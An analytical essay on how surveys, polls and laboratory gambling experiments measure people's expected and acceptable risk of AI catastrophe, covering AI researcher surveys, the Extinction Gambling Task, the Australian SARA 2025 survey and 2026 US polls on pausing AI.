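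In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace, who leads the survey, uses the same kind of logic to combine the groups. If the risk is at least 5% within 100 years, it must be at least 5% over all time, so answers from a group that saw the time limit can still support a claim about total risk. This inference is valid for one person with consistent beliefs, but it is less secure across groups, since the answers about loss of control broke a rule of that kind. Grace's headline claim that the median researcher sees at least a 5% risk still holds because every group's median was at least 5%.

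Every respondent also answered a fourth question, which asked them to assume that machines will eventually be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%. The assumption should have raised the answers, if anything, but having to divide 100% among five outcomes probably kept people from entering very high numbers.

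### Whether the questions presuppose the danger

Some researchers reject the survey's approach. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who read the questions and declined to take part. Dietterich said that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and objected that respondents had to assume in some questions that machines that outperform humans at everything would arrive. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, complaining that the questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen, what the AI could do or when.

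Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. In the FAQ, Grace adds that half the respondents answered questions about everyday problems such as misinformation and inequality before they saw any mention of extinction, and that the three extinction wordings came at the end. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and 95% of those who answered anything finished. Even if all the dropouts had been the least worried people, the median would still have been 5%. It was also 5% among those who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines.

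This is a good answer to the charge that worried people skewed the sample. But Dietterich's complaint is that a question about extinction could suggest the idea to anyone who reads it, even in a representative sample. The results address part of that complaint. Only the fourth question included the assumption that such machines will exist, and it had the lowest mean. When a question named a mechanism, as van Erven wanted, the answers rose. But everyone in the survey read the word "extinction" before answering, so its effect remains unknown.

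Grace also concedes that the answers can't be used to tell how much probability people put on literal extinction. Some respondents wrote about other very bad outcomes in their comments. A 100-year limit may mean something different for permanent disempowerment, which could happen gradually over decades, than for a sudden catastrophe.

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years closer, from 2060 to 2047, but their estimates of the risk from future AI advances hardly changed. The median stayed at 5%, and the mean rose from 15.7% to 16.2%. Researchers may believe that the danger depends on how the transition goes and not on when it happens, although having less time to prepare should make it somewhat worse. Only 149 people answered the risk question in 2022, so a modest change could have gone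 unnoticed.

Grace ran another wave in 2024, but AI Impacts still listed its results as coming soon in October 2025, and they do not appear to have come out since. In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In the 2023 survey, 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. These questions differ too much to measure a trend, and neither was about an acceptable probability.

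### Ten years and fifty years

The American public distinguished more clearly between periods. Rethink Priorities' April 2023 poll estimated that 9% of adults thought AI at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years, and 22% within fifty. The probability cannot fall as the period gets longer, so the answers moved in the right direction. It is impossible to say how far they should have moved, because the share of people who choose a phrase like "moderately likely" need not rise in proportion to the risk they perceive.

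The same people appear to have answered both poll questions. Anyone who has just answered about the next ten years and then sees "fifty" can tell that the pollsters are interested in the difference. The AI researchers each saw only one wording, so they had no such cue. That could explain why the period mattered more in the poll, though the two studies also differed in the people and periods involved.

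The public's median estimates of the risk of AI-caused extinction in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, 0.001% by 2030 and 2% by 2100, differed even more. At a constant yearly risk, 2% by 2100 would mean about 0.2% by 2030, roughly 200 times the public's median. Respondents evidently thought nearly all the danger lay after 2030, which is hard to reconcile with either a constant yearly risk or complete indifference to dates.

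### Asking for a date or a probability

Researchers' forecasts of when machines will outperform humans at every task differed depending on whether they gave a probability for a set year or a year for a set probability, although the two should agree. Grace and colleagues call these the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities framings. Researchers given the fixed-years framing put the 50% point 34 years away, while those given the fixed-probabilities framing put it 17 years away. Surveys in 2016 and 2022 had found the same pattern. Grace and colleagues average the two framings because nobody knows which is more accurate.

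Describing the event differently had an even larger effect. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but they gave the same chance for every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the dates should be close. Part of the gap may have other causes, because only the question about tasks told people to assume that science continues without major disruption, and people asked about occupations thought about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers before answering.

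These questions measure timing, but timing affects any risk with a deadline. If a catastrophe can happen only once such machines exist, the risk by a certain date is the chance that they exist by then multiplied by the chance that they bring disaster. Suppose a person thinks the chance of disaster is 10% and that it would follow quickly. With that same opinion about how dangerous AI is, the risk would reach 5% in 2047 using the forecast for tasks, but not until 2116 using the forecast for occupations, which is after the "by 2100" period in many surveys.

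*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* found a much smaller gap when people forecast whether AI would have subjective experiences. The medians below are from May 2024.

| | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Chance by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Year with a 10% chance | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year with a 50% chance | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year with a 90% chance | 2100 | 2075 |

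After fitting a curve to each person's answers, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues found no significant difference between asking for years and asking for probabilities. The raw answers are consistent for 2034, where the stated probabilities of 25% and 30% lie between the 10% that people who named years expected by 2030 and the 50% they expected by 2050. The raw answers diverge for later dates. Members of the public who named years reached 90% by 2075, while those who gave probabilities reached only 60% by 2100.

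The answer options may have caused this. People who named years could not choose "never", yet the median member of the public saw a 25% chance that AI would never have subjective experience. For someone who believes that, there is no year by which AI is 90% likely to have it, but they still had to enter one. A question such as "In what year would the risk of an AI catastrophe reach 1%?" would also need a "never" option, for people who think the risk will stay below 1%.

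### Discounting and the failure to add up

People could accept more risk over a long period for two reasons. They may discount, giving less weight to harm that comes later, or they may fail to add up yearly risks, judging one year's risk as though it were the total. Someone who discounts but adds correctly should find "0.07% a year until 2100" and "5% by 2100, spread evenly" equally acceptable, while someone who doesn't add up should find the yearly version far more acceptable.

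The table shows how four hypothetical people, who would all accept at most a 1% total risk over ten years, should answer when asked about the 74 years to 2100. One of them, the discounter, gives harm 3% less weight for each year of delay.

| Person | Highest total risk by 2100 | Highest yearly risk until 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Has a fixed limit on total risk | 1% | 0.014% |
| Has the same limit but discounts later harm | 2.1% | 0.029% |
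| Has a fixed limit on yearly risk | 7.1% | 0.1% |
| Does not add up | 1% | 1% |

Distinguishing someone with a fixed limit on total risk from someone who doesn't add up yearly risks requires a question about yearly risk, because both would give 1% as their total limit for either ten years or 74 years. A yearly risk of 1% until 2100 gives a total risk of 52%, which the person who doesn't add up yearly risks would presumably reject if they saw it. Giving 1% for both periods is not necessarily a mistake, because human extinction can happen only once and a person may reasonably have one limit for it, whatever the period.

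Discounting is not obviously a mistake either, but it can reflect different attitudes. A 70-year-old may care less about 2090 because they expect to be dead by then. Another person may hope that a later generation will find a way to prevent the catastrophe. People can also discount benefits, which complicates questions that offer a delay in return for less risk, such as those in SARA 2025. A respondent might reject a ten-year delay because a cure in 2046 is worth little to them rather than because they are comfortable with the higher risk.

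Mismatched periods can also distort comparisons between the risk people expect and the risk they would accept. Someone might expect a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2050, which is about 0.2% a year, and accept a risk of up to 1%. The risk they expect exceeds their limit if the 1% covers the whole period, but is well below it if the 1% is per year. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release gives 2050 as the date for the likelihood question but gives no period for the threshold that respondents set for themselves.

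To find out which kind of person is common, researchers could randomly assign people to state the highest risk they would accept in total over ten years, in total until 2100, or per year until 2100. Those who gave a yearly figure would then see the total it implies and could revise their answer. If most people who answered 1% a year lowered it after seeing the 52% total risk by 2100, the yearly figure was not their real limit.

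## Laboratory gambles in which players can be wiped out

Paid laboratory gambles show how people treat a stated chance of ruin when their choice has consequences. A player who takes a 5% risk may lose real money a second later, though usually less than the price of a coffee, while someone who says in a survey that they would accept a 1% yearly risk from AI loses nothing if the answer is careless. The gambles don't measure which risks people say they would accept or how likely they think an AI catastrophe is.

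Gambles for imaginary money usually give results comparable to gambles for real money, according to *Loss, gain and choice difficulty in gambling patients*, a study of people with gambling disorder. But the study itself used imaginary money and found no loss aversion, even in healthy volunteers, and it lists the lack of real payment as one possible reason.

### The Extinction Gambling Task

Maier, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing the Extinction Gambling Task*, had players choose 100 times between two lotteries:

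| Lottery | Chance of winning nothing | Chance of a prize | Chance of extinction | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50% | 50% chance of 1p | None | 0.5p |
| Risky | 47.5% | 47.5% chance of 10p | 5% | 4.75p |

A player who drew extinction could earn nothing more. They kept their earlier earnings in the Keep version and lost them in the Lose version. They still had to click through the remaining rounds, with a mushroom cloud on the screen in place of their piggy bank, so extinction didn't save them any time. Players knew the probabilities, the prizes and the number of rounds, and had 20 practice rounds first.

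In the Keep version, the best strategy (the one with the highest average earnings) is to play safe early and gamble later, because extinction in the first round costs a player 99 rounds of future earnings and extinction in the last round costs none.

To find the right moment to switch, compare what one gamble adds with what it puts at stake. It adds 4.75p − 0.5p = 4.25p on average, but carries a 5% chance of losing all later earnings. Suppose n risky rounds are still to come. The first is worth 4.75p, the second 4.75p × 0.95 because the player must survive the first to reach it, and so on. Together they are worth:

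4.75p × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95^(n−1)) = 95p × (1 − 0.95^n)

Gambling now makes sense if 5% of this sum is less than 4.25p. In round 56, with 44 risky rounds still to come, 5% of the sum is just over 4.25p, so the player should wait. In round 57, with 43 to come, it falls to 4.23p, so the player should start gambling.

This strategy earns 113p on average, compared with 50p for always playing safe and 94p for always gambling, but it gives the player only a 10% chance (0.95^44) of reaching the end. A 90% chance of extinction is acceptable here only because the game stops at round 100 anyway, whereas humanity has no known last round after which there would be nothing left to lose.

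In the Lose version, a gamble puts 5% of past and future earnings at stake. Since 5% of 85p is 4.25p, gambling raises average earnings roughly as long as the player expects to finish with less than 85p. A player who always plays safe earns 50p, and with average luck it takes about eight gambles to raise the expected total to 85p. To maximize average earnings, the player should make these gambles early and then stop, and should stop sooner after a run of wins because there is more to lose. The gambles raise average earnings only from 50p to about 57p and carry a one-in-three chance of ending with nothing, so a player who turns them down is being cautious rather than making a mistake.

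### What the players did

After excluding people who failed comprehension or attention checks, Maier and colleagues had 157 players, 90 in the Keep version and 67 in the Lose version.

| | Keep | Lose |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated share choosing the risky lottery at round 50 | 47% | 10% |
| Direction over the 100 rounds | More gambling towards the end | Less gambling over time |
| Players who survived all 100 rounds | 23% | 57% |
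| Expected survivors under the best strategy | 10% | 67% |

The risk was 5% and the top prize 10p in both versions, yet far more people gambled at round 50 when extinction left their savings intact. The two versions had different consequences, so this is not a framing effect. But it suggests that when a survey states the probability of a "catastrophe" without saying what it would destroy, the answers may depend on what respondents assume they would lose.

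Maier and colleagues conclude that Keep players were too cautious, because more of them survived than would have under the best strategy. In the Lose version, the difference could be due to chance. But survival depends on how many times players gambled, not on when they did. At round 50 of the Keep version, a player following the best strategy would never gamble, while nearly half of the real players did. *Risky choices with potentially 'fatal' outcomes*, a 2023 conference abstract by Maier, Kellen and colleagues, described players as "far too risk-seeking in early trials". Keep players therefore seem to have gambled too much when they had many rounds left to lose, and too little near the end, when they had almost none.

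*Decision making under extinction risk*, a fuller study with three experiments, suggests a reason. Players generally chose sensible kinds of strategy, but they neglected opportunity costs, the future earnings they would lose to extinction. They also chased losses and responded too little to the size of the stakes. Schubert and colleagues found something similar when they asked people how bad human extinction would be. Many more people called it uniquely bad after being reminded of the future it would destroy.

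In the 2026 follow-up *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk*, players could pay to reduce their risk of extinction. The risk was 2.5%, 5% or 10% depending on the round, and each 2p payment halved it for that round. Suppose a player has £1 at stake, counting past and future earnings. Halving a 10% risk saves 5p on average, halving a 5% risk saves 2.5p, and halving a 2.5% risk saves 1.25p. Since each payment costs 2p, the player should pay twice when the risk is 10%, once when it is 5%, and not at all when it is 2.5%.

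Participants in Elga and colleagues' study paid too much to reduce small risks and too little to reduce large ones, and were wiped out more often than they would have been under the best strategy. They also spread their money too evenly across disasters. If people treat risks of 2.5% and 10% as more alike than they are, their survey answers could be too strict about the smaller risk and too lenient about the larger one.

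### One ruinous option or two

All these risks are far above the limits that aviation and nuclear regulators use. *Human decision making in black swan situations* (Perfors and Van Dam, 2018) tested much smaller ones. In its first experiment, 519 Americans received between 3,000 and 7,000 points, worth 30 to 70 cents, and chose between two options. For some players, only one option could wipe out their points, with a chance of 1 in 1,000. For the others, both options could, one with a chance of 1 in 10,000 and the other with a chance of 15 in 10,000. The more dangerous option always offered bigger gains.

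About 56% of players chose the option with no risk of ruin when there was one, judging by the reported test statistics. When both options carried some risk, about 69% chose the more dangerous one. Players apparently noticed whether ruin was possible but paid little attention to how likely it was. If they had rounded 1 in 1,000 down to zero, most of them would have gambled in the first case too.

Perfors and Van Dam then ran a second experiment with ruin about ten times as likely, which made the less dangerous option clearly better on average. Players facing two ruinous options still leaned towards the worse one. That preference disappeared only when they had to choose a plan for 2,000 games in a row. Players in both experiments were somewhat more cautious when planning for 2,000 games, but a 1 in 1,000 chance per game adds up to an 86% chance of at least one wipeout. (They could start earning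 again afterwards, so this was ruin rather than extinction.)

Many questions about AI risk imply that refusing is safe. If a question added that another country would probably build the system anyway, both options would carry a risk, and respondents might start comparing only the benefits. Perfors and Van Dam suggest using this tendency to promote vaccination, by stressing that every choice carries some risk. A respondent who accepts more AI risk after being told about the other country may be reasonable, since refusing would protect them less, but ignoring a fifteenfold difference between two risks is harder to defend.

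Players made much the same choices whether they had 3,000 points or 7,000. Perfors and Van Dam take this as a sign that players were thinking about losing "everything" rather than the money, which would make the small stakes less of a problem. But the smallest and largest stakes differed by only 40 cents, which they concede may have been too little to matter. The instructions always said "lose everything", and they left testing a version that named the number of points for later work. None of the extinction or ruin gambles described here randomly varied the wording of a single outcome, so they can't show whether wording changes the risks people take.

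### Risks people read about and risks they live with

People treat a rare danger differently depending on whether they read its probability or learn it by trial and error. *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) drew attention to this difference, and *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) reviews later research. In a typical experiment, some people read the probabilities while others press buttons on a screen and see what each one pays.

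Offered a choice between losing 3 for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32, most people who read a description of the options accept the certain loss. Most of those who instead learn about the options by pressing buttons choose the gamble, as though the big loss were rarer than it is. For events with a probability of 5% or lower, the two groups' choices differ by 13.3 percentage points on average. When one option is risky and the other safe, the average gap is 18.7 points.

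Small samples explain part of this gap, because someone who takes a 5% risk ten times has a 60% chance of never seeing the bad outcome. Hertwig and Wulff calculate that a doctor would have to give 3,466 measles vaccinations to have an even chance of seeing a rarer outcome, a seizure that affects 2 children in 10,000. Bad experiences can make people more cautious, at least for a while. Young drivers, for example, drove more carefully for at least two months after a severe collision.

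Extinction allows no such correction because, as Maier and colleagues point out, anyone who thinks about its probability is still alive and so has never experienced it. Each year of using AI without a disaster therefore adds to people's sense that it is safe, even if the risk hasn't changed. Hertwig and Wulff find that when people have both a written description and their own experience, they often give more weight to the experience. If this applies to AI, people may refuse a 1% risk in a survey but still be willing to use systems that carry it. Surveys with identical wording could also find tolerance rising over the years.

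People who give a high estimate of a risk don't necessarily act cautiously either. In *Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events*, Szollosi, Liang and colleagues examine why people can overestimate how often a rare event happens yet act as though it were rarer than it is.

In all these experiments, the bad outcome has a true probability that people can read or gradually discover, but nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe. Hertwig and Wulff call a situation with neither a reliable description nor any experience "unknown territory", which research on the gap between decisions from description and decisions from experience does not address.

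### When others share the loss

Players in the Extinction Gambling Task bear the whole loss themselves, whereas an AI company would impose most of it on other people. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies that each gain from arriving earlier but bear only part of the danger their speed creates. With illustrative numbers, three racing companies get through the dangerous period in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule.

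Experiments on shared extinction are still at an early stage. *Stage 1 Registered Report* is a published plan for one, and no results seem to have appeared yet. The experiment would compare people playing alone with people playing in groups, to find out whether they take extreme risks because they misunderstand them or because they fail to cooperate. It would also test whether teaching the best strategy or letting groups vote helps. In an earlier group game, Bilancini, Boncinelli and colleagues found that the threat of a severe adverse event didn't change how much people cooperated, but the players had no control over whether the event happened (*Cooperation is unaffected by the threat of severe adverse events*).

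*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) is the experiment closest to AI. Two players acted as technology companies in a race. In each round, Safe development moved a player forward 1 step, while Unsafe development moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The player who got further won 100 points, and players who tied split the prize. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

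Under the payment rules, a player's best choice depends on the rival. Races last nine rounds on average, and the table shows the average earnings of a player who makes the same choice in every round of a race that long.

| Maximum risk | Safe against a Safe rival | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival | Unsafe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
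| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

When the maximum risk is 60% or 90%, a player whose rival always chooses Safe does better to always choose Safe too. If the rival always chooses Unsafe, the player does better by always choosing Unsafe than by always choosing Safe, even at 90%.

Among the 338 people in the analysis, those facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%. The rival's behaviour predicted their choices better. When two players were level, a player who had just chosen Safe had nearly twice the odds of switching to Unsafe if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Players who fell behind also tended to take more risks. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these analyses in advance, so the patterns need a fresh test. The race is also a poor model of a catastrophe that kills everyone, because the setback hit only the player who took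 the risk.

A separate gambling test of each person's attitude to risk did not predict who would choose Unsafe. In another experiment, each participant completed three questionnaires about risk and four risk-taking tasks. There was little sign that their answers matched their behaviour or that caution in one task carried over to another. People's stated tolerance for AI risk may therefore be a poor guide to what they would do if they ran an AI company that was losing a race.

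## Surveys that ask the public how much AI risk is acceptable

Most people can influence the risks an AI company takes only through their governments. Surveys are one way for governments to learn what risks the public would accept. SARA 2025, the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence, appears to be the only survey of a general population to include probabilities in questions about acceptable AI risk. American pollsters asked about pausing and slowing AI in September 2026, but their questions didn't include probabilities.

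### What 933 Australians would accept

SARA 2025 measured tolerance with a benchmark question, questions about delay and a question about benefits. The table paraphrases these questions from Noetel's article and adds two questions about regulation from the same survey.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Should AI be at least as safe as commercial aviation? | 94% yes |
| Would you support delaying advanced AI by 10 years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%? | 80% yes |
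| Would you support a 50-year delay? | A majority yes |
| Would you accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer? | Half would not |
| Are you more worried that the government will regulate AI too little or too much? | 74% too little, 26% too much |
| Should the government put managing risks or driving innovation first? | 72% managing risks |

The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) dates the survey's technical report to 26 November 2025. Neither that announcement nor Noetel's article gives the exact wording, answer options or question order, or mentions random assignment. The order could matter, because 1% may look small to someone who has just read about a risk of 5%. In a sample of 933, chance can also move a share near 50% by about three percentage points in either direction, so the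 survey doesn't establish whether most Australians would refuse the 1% risk.

The ten-year delay has a downside, so support for it is more informative than agreement that AI should be safe. The number of lives saved by cutting the risk by 4.5 percentage points depends on what respondents count as a catastrophe. The cut would save an average of 360 million lives if a catastrophe means extinction, but 450,000 if it means 10 million deaths, the threshold that the Institute for Security and Technology used. Noetel mentions biological weapons and nuclear strikes as possible causes of disaster, and either could kill far fewer people than extinction would.

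Support for a 50-year delay is more surprising, because many of the adults who backed it would not live to see advanced AI. They may care more about their descendants than about benefiting themselves, or they may not expect much benefit. Roy Morgan's October 2025 poll suggests that many Australians expect little benefit. When 3,543 people had to choose, 65% said that AI creates more problems than it solves, up eight points since 2023.

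The question about climate change and longer lives offered a very large benefit. Someone who expects to live another 40 years and cares only about their own lifespan would get a 99% chance of 60 years by accepting. That averages 59.4 years even if the catastrophe would kill them immediately. By that measure, the offer would be worth accepting at any risk below one in three. Yet half of the respondents turned it down at a 1% risk.

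Some people who refused may have been thinking of their children and later generations, for whom extinction would be a much bigger loss than one person's 40 years. Others may have doubted that AI would deliver the benefits, and others may think that nobody has the right to gamble with everyone's lives. People in this last group would probably refuse even a one-in-a-million risk, while someone who doubted the benefits might accept 1% if the offer were more believable.

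### Airline safety and a 1% risk

The 94% of respondents who wanted AI to be as safe as flying seem to tolerate a risk of about 1 in 30 million, the risk of dying on one flight. But about half of the sample did not refuse a 1% risk, which is 300,000 times as large.

The simplest explanation is that the larger risk came with larger benefits. Chauncey Starr proposed that acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, so a benefit 67 times as large would allow a risk 300,000 times as large, though this law held up poorly when others reanalysed his data. Twenty years of life and a stable climate are plausibly worth more than 67 flights.

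People may also have had different things in mind when answering the two questions. "AI systems" in the aviation question could mean chatbots, medical software or self-driving cars, which can fail many times and harm a few people each time, much as aircraft do. The 1% question is about a single chance of catastrophe. A person could reasonably want every AI product to be as safe as an aircraft and still accept one risk of catastrophe in return for a large benefit.

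Some respondents may have found 1% reassuringly low. *Australians are concerned about AI risks* reports that in an earlier SARA survey, in 2024, about one in three Australians thought AI was at least "moderately likely" to cause human extinction within 50 years. Someone who believes that, and who expects companies to build advanced AI whatever the public thinks, might see a 1% risk with benefits as an improvement. Their answer would then be weak evidence of how much risk they would accept if they could have none.

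Two less flattering explanations are that people have little sense of the difference between 1% and 1 in 30 million, and that almost anyone will agree with an attractive standard when agreeing doesn't require them to give anything up. Few people would want AI to be less safe than an airliner if nobody mentions the trade-offs of making it safer.

The other results count against the idea that people were only being agreeable. In the delay question, choosing safety meant accepting a delay, and 80% still chose it. The two questions about regulation made respondents choose between two answers, so a habit of agreeing couldn't favour either one. Nearly three-quarters chose the more cautious answer each time. The aviation question let people agree without giving anything up, which may still have raised its figure from something like 75% or 80% to 94%, but the questions differ in too many ways to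 estimate the effect by subtracting one figure from another.

The benefits, the single gamble and the 1% figure all appeared in the same question, so the published shares don't show which of them, if any, made people more willing to take the risk. Comparing individual respondents would not help much either. If wanting airline-grade safety reflects a real tolerance, people who want it should refuse the 1% risk more often than people who don't. But only about 56 of the 933 respondents did not want it, and a share based on 56 people can be off by 13 points either way. It would be more useful to offer some people the 1% risk with no benefit, and to tell others that airline-grade safety would delay AI by ten years.

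### Where "4,000 times" comes from

Noetel's headline claim is that Australia's "AI safety gap" is 4,000 times bigger than people think. In the article, this figure comes from expert forecasters, who put the risk from AI 4,000 times higher than that of commercial aviation. AI experts put it about 30,000 times higher. Dividing the lowest forecast, a 2% chance of catastrophe by 2100, by the 1 in 30 million risk of a flight gives 600,000, so the 4,000 figure was not calculated that way.

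Noetel also compares the risk to five Dreamliners crashing every day. With about 330 people on each aircraft, that would kill roughly 600,000 people a year, 4,000 times the 150 deaths a year the article gives for aviation. The comparison therefore seems to be of average deaths per year.

The article doesn't show how a 2% chance of catastrophe becomes 600,000 deaths a year, but a calculation using forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament comes close to reproducing both multiples. The calculation below uses the tournament's median forecasts for extinction caused by AI and Noetel's figures of 2% and 12% for any AI catastrophe. It assumes that the population is 8 billion and that a catastrophe short of extinction kills a tenth of people, the tournament's minimum for a catastrophe.

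| Step | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Chance of a lesser catastrophe | 1.62% | 9% |
| Average deaths from extinction | 30 million | 240 million |
| Average deaths from a lesser catastrophe | 13 million | 72 million |
| Average deaths per year over 74 years | 590,000 | 4.2 million |
| Divided by 150 aviation deaths per year | 3,900 | 28,000 |

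This is a reconstruction, and Noetel may have reached the numbers differently. If it is right, the units match, because both figures in the division are deaths per year. But aviation kills a fairly small number of people in most years, whereas the AI figure is an average over many possible futures, in most of which nobody dies. Slovic and colleagues found that people judge a hazard partly by its potential for catastrophe, so many would not regard 590,000 deaths a year as the same risk as a small chance of everybody dying, even if the averages were equal.

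The comparison also spreads aviation deaths over the whole world, including people who never fly. For an average person, the AI figure is an annual risk of about 1 in 13,700. Someone who takes ten flights a year has an annual risk of about 1 in 3 million from flying, so AI would be about 220 times as dangerous to them as their flights.

Airline deaths also vary from year to year. Avionews reproduces figures from the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, showing that 244 people died on board aircraft in 2024 and 394 in 2025, with an average of 198 a year over five years. Dividing the same 590,000 deaths by these numbers gives about 2,400, 1,500 and 3,000. Two crashes, Air India 171 and PSA Airlines 5342, caused more than 77% of the deaths in 2025, according to ATC News' *IATA Releases 2025 Safety Report*. IATA's measure of fatality risk averaged 0.12 per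 million flights over the five years, or 1 in 8.3 million, which is more than three times the risk that Noetel gives. Part of the difference may be that IATA's measure counts every flight equally, however many people are on board.

But the comparison with aviation depends far more on the likelihood estimates than on the aviation statistics. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of college graduates, the median estimate of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 2% when people answered in percentages and 1 in 30 million when they answered in odds. A 2% chance works out to 2.2 million expected deaths a year, which would make AI about 14,000 times as deadly as aviation, while a 1 in 30 million chance works out to fewer than four a year, which would make AI about 40 times safer than aviation.

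None of these multiples uses a measured level of risk that people would accept. The 4,000 figure compares a forecast with a safety record, and only the aviation question connects that record to what Australians want. If the 1% question were the standard instead, the lowest forecast, 2%, would be twice as high as the standard, assuming that both risks cover the same period. An official trying to show that AI falls far short of public expectations would quote the first comparison, while an AI company would prefer the second.

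### Pausing and slowing AI in the polls of September 2026

In September 2026, American pollsters asked whether AI development should continue at its current pace. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, had just called for slowing the development of advanced AI, and many respondents had probably heard their proposal.

The London firm Public First polled 2,064 adults online for Politico on September 13–15, asking them to choose between two positions. The Express Tribune reports that 48% thought AI was "good enough" and wanted a pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted development to continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. Some opinions are hard to express because each position includes a reason. People who want a pause because of jobs, or who think AI isn't good enough yet but is too dangerous to continue, have to choose a statement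 they only partly agree with.

When asked whether advanced AI could destroy humanity, 17% of respondents in the same poll called it "almost certain", 20% saw a "significant" risk and 26% saw a moderate one. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none, according to Landymore (2026), *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. The first three groups total 63%, so at least 15% of the sample saw at least a moderate risk but didn't choose the pause.

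| 2024 vote | At least a moderate risk | Pause | Continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamala Harris | 70% | 58% | 28% |
| Donald Trump | 60% | 44% | 40% |

The two groups of voters disagreed somewhat more about what to do than about how dangerous AI is. The same share of each group called the destruction of humanity "almost certain". Trump voters may be willing to accept more risk, but they may also trust a pause less, or expect more from the benefits the other answer mentioned.

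Later that month, Quinnipiac University's poll *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered four options instead of two. 30% of respondents thought companies should "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", and 47% thought they should slow down. CBS News's *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

In Politico's poll, 48% chose to pause AI when the only alternative was to continue. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac also offered the option of slowing down, and 30% chose to halt AI, while 77% chose either stopping or slowing. Support for a halt probably didn't fall that much in two weeks. More likely, many people who chose Politico's pause would have preferred to slow down. The polls differ in other ways too, so they can't show exactly how much the extra options mattered, but a politician could use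 one poll to argue that the public supports a halt and the other to argue that it doesn't.

In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), Ortutay and Sanders report that 64% of adults told the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC in a poll that AI was developing "too fast", while 27% said "about right" and 8% "too slow". The poll didn't mention stopping or slowing AI, so someone who said "too fast" may want a halt, a slightly slower schedule or just more time to find another job.

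### Safety standards and competition with China

In a Quinnipiac poll, 86% of respondents supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed. Like the delay questions in SARA 2025, this question asks people to weigh safety against delay. But it doesn't specify how long the slowdown would be, so some respondents may have pictured a few months of tests and others a decade.

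Respondents also had to imagine the safety standard. A rule that allowed a 1% chance of catastrophe and one that allowed a one-in-a-billion chance would both be independent safety standards, and people who support the idea have not chosen between them. The option to stop until safety "can be evaluated" is even vaguer. Read literally, it only requires an evaluation, so a company that measured a 5% risk of catastrophe could carry on, though most people who chose this option presumably wanted the systems to pass the evaluation.

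The main argument for accepting more risk is competition with China, and pollsters have tested it in two ways. In a Fox News poll that made registered voters choose, eight in ten favoured careful development to manage the risks, and two in ten favoured moving fast to stay ahead of countries such as China (Balara 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). In the Associated Press and NORC poll, people rated each goal separately. Eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half considered competing with China extremely or very important (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

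The second poll had people rate control and competition separately, so they could favor both, and their answers reveal little about what they would give up. The Fox poll made people choose, but it didn't say how much safer the careful approach would be or how far ahead China might get. A person could pick "careful" because they think America would lose nothing by it. They might answer differently if they thought caution would lower the risk of catastrophe from 2% to 1.9% and put China three years ahead. The Institute for Security and Technology came closer to measuring this trade-off when it had national security professionals set a threshold for continuing to push for American leadership in AI, though specialists' views may differ from the public's.

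### Why support for a pause doesn't give a number

Someone who considers only catastrophic risk, and believes a pause would reduce it, should support a pause if they expect more risk than they would accept. Whether they support one shows which of the two levels is higher, but not what either level is. The four people below are invented.

| Person | Risk they expect | Highest risk they would accept | Supports a pause |
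|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 30% | 10% | Yes |
| Ben | 5% | 10% | No |
| Carla | 1% | 0.1% | Yes |
| Dev | 0.01% | 1 in a million | Yes |

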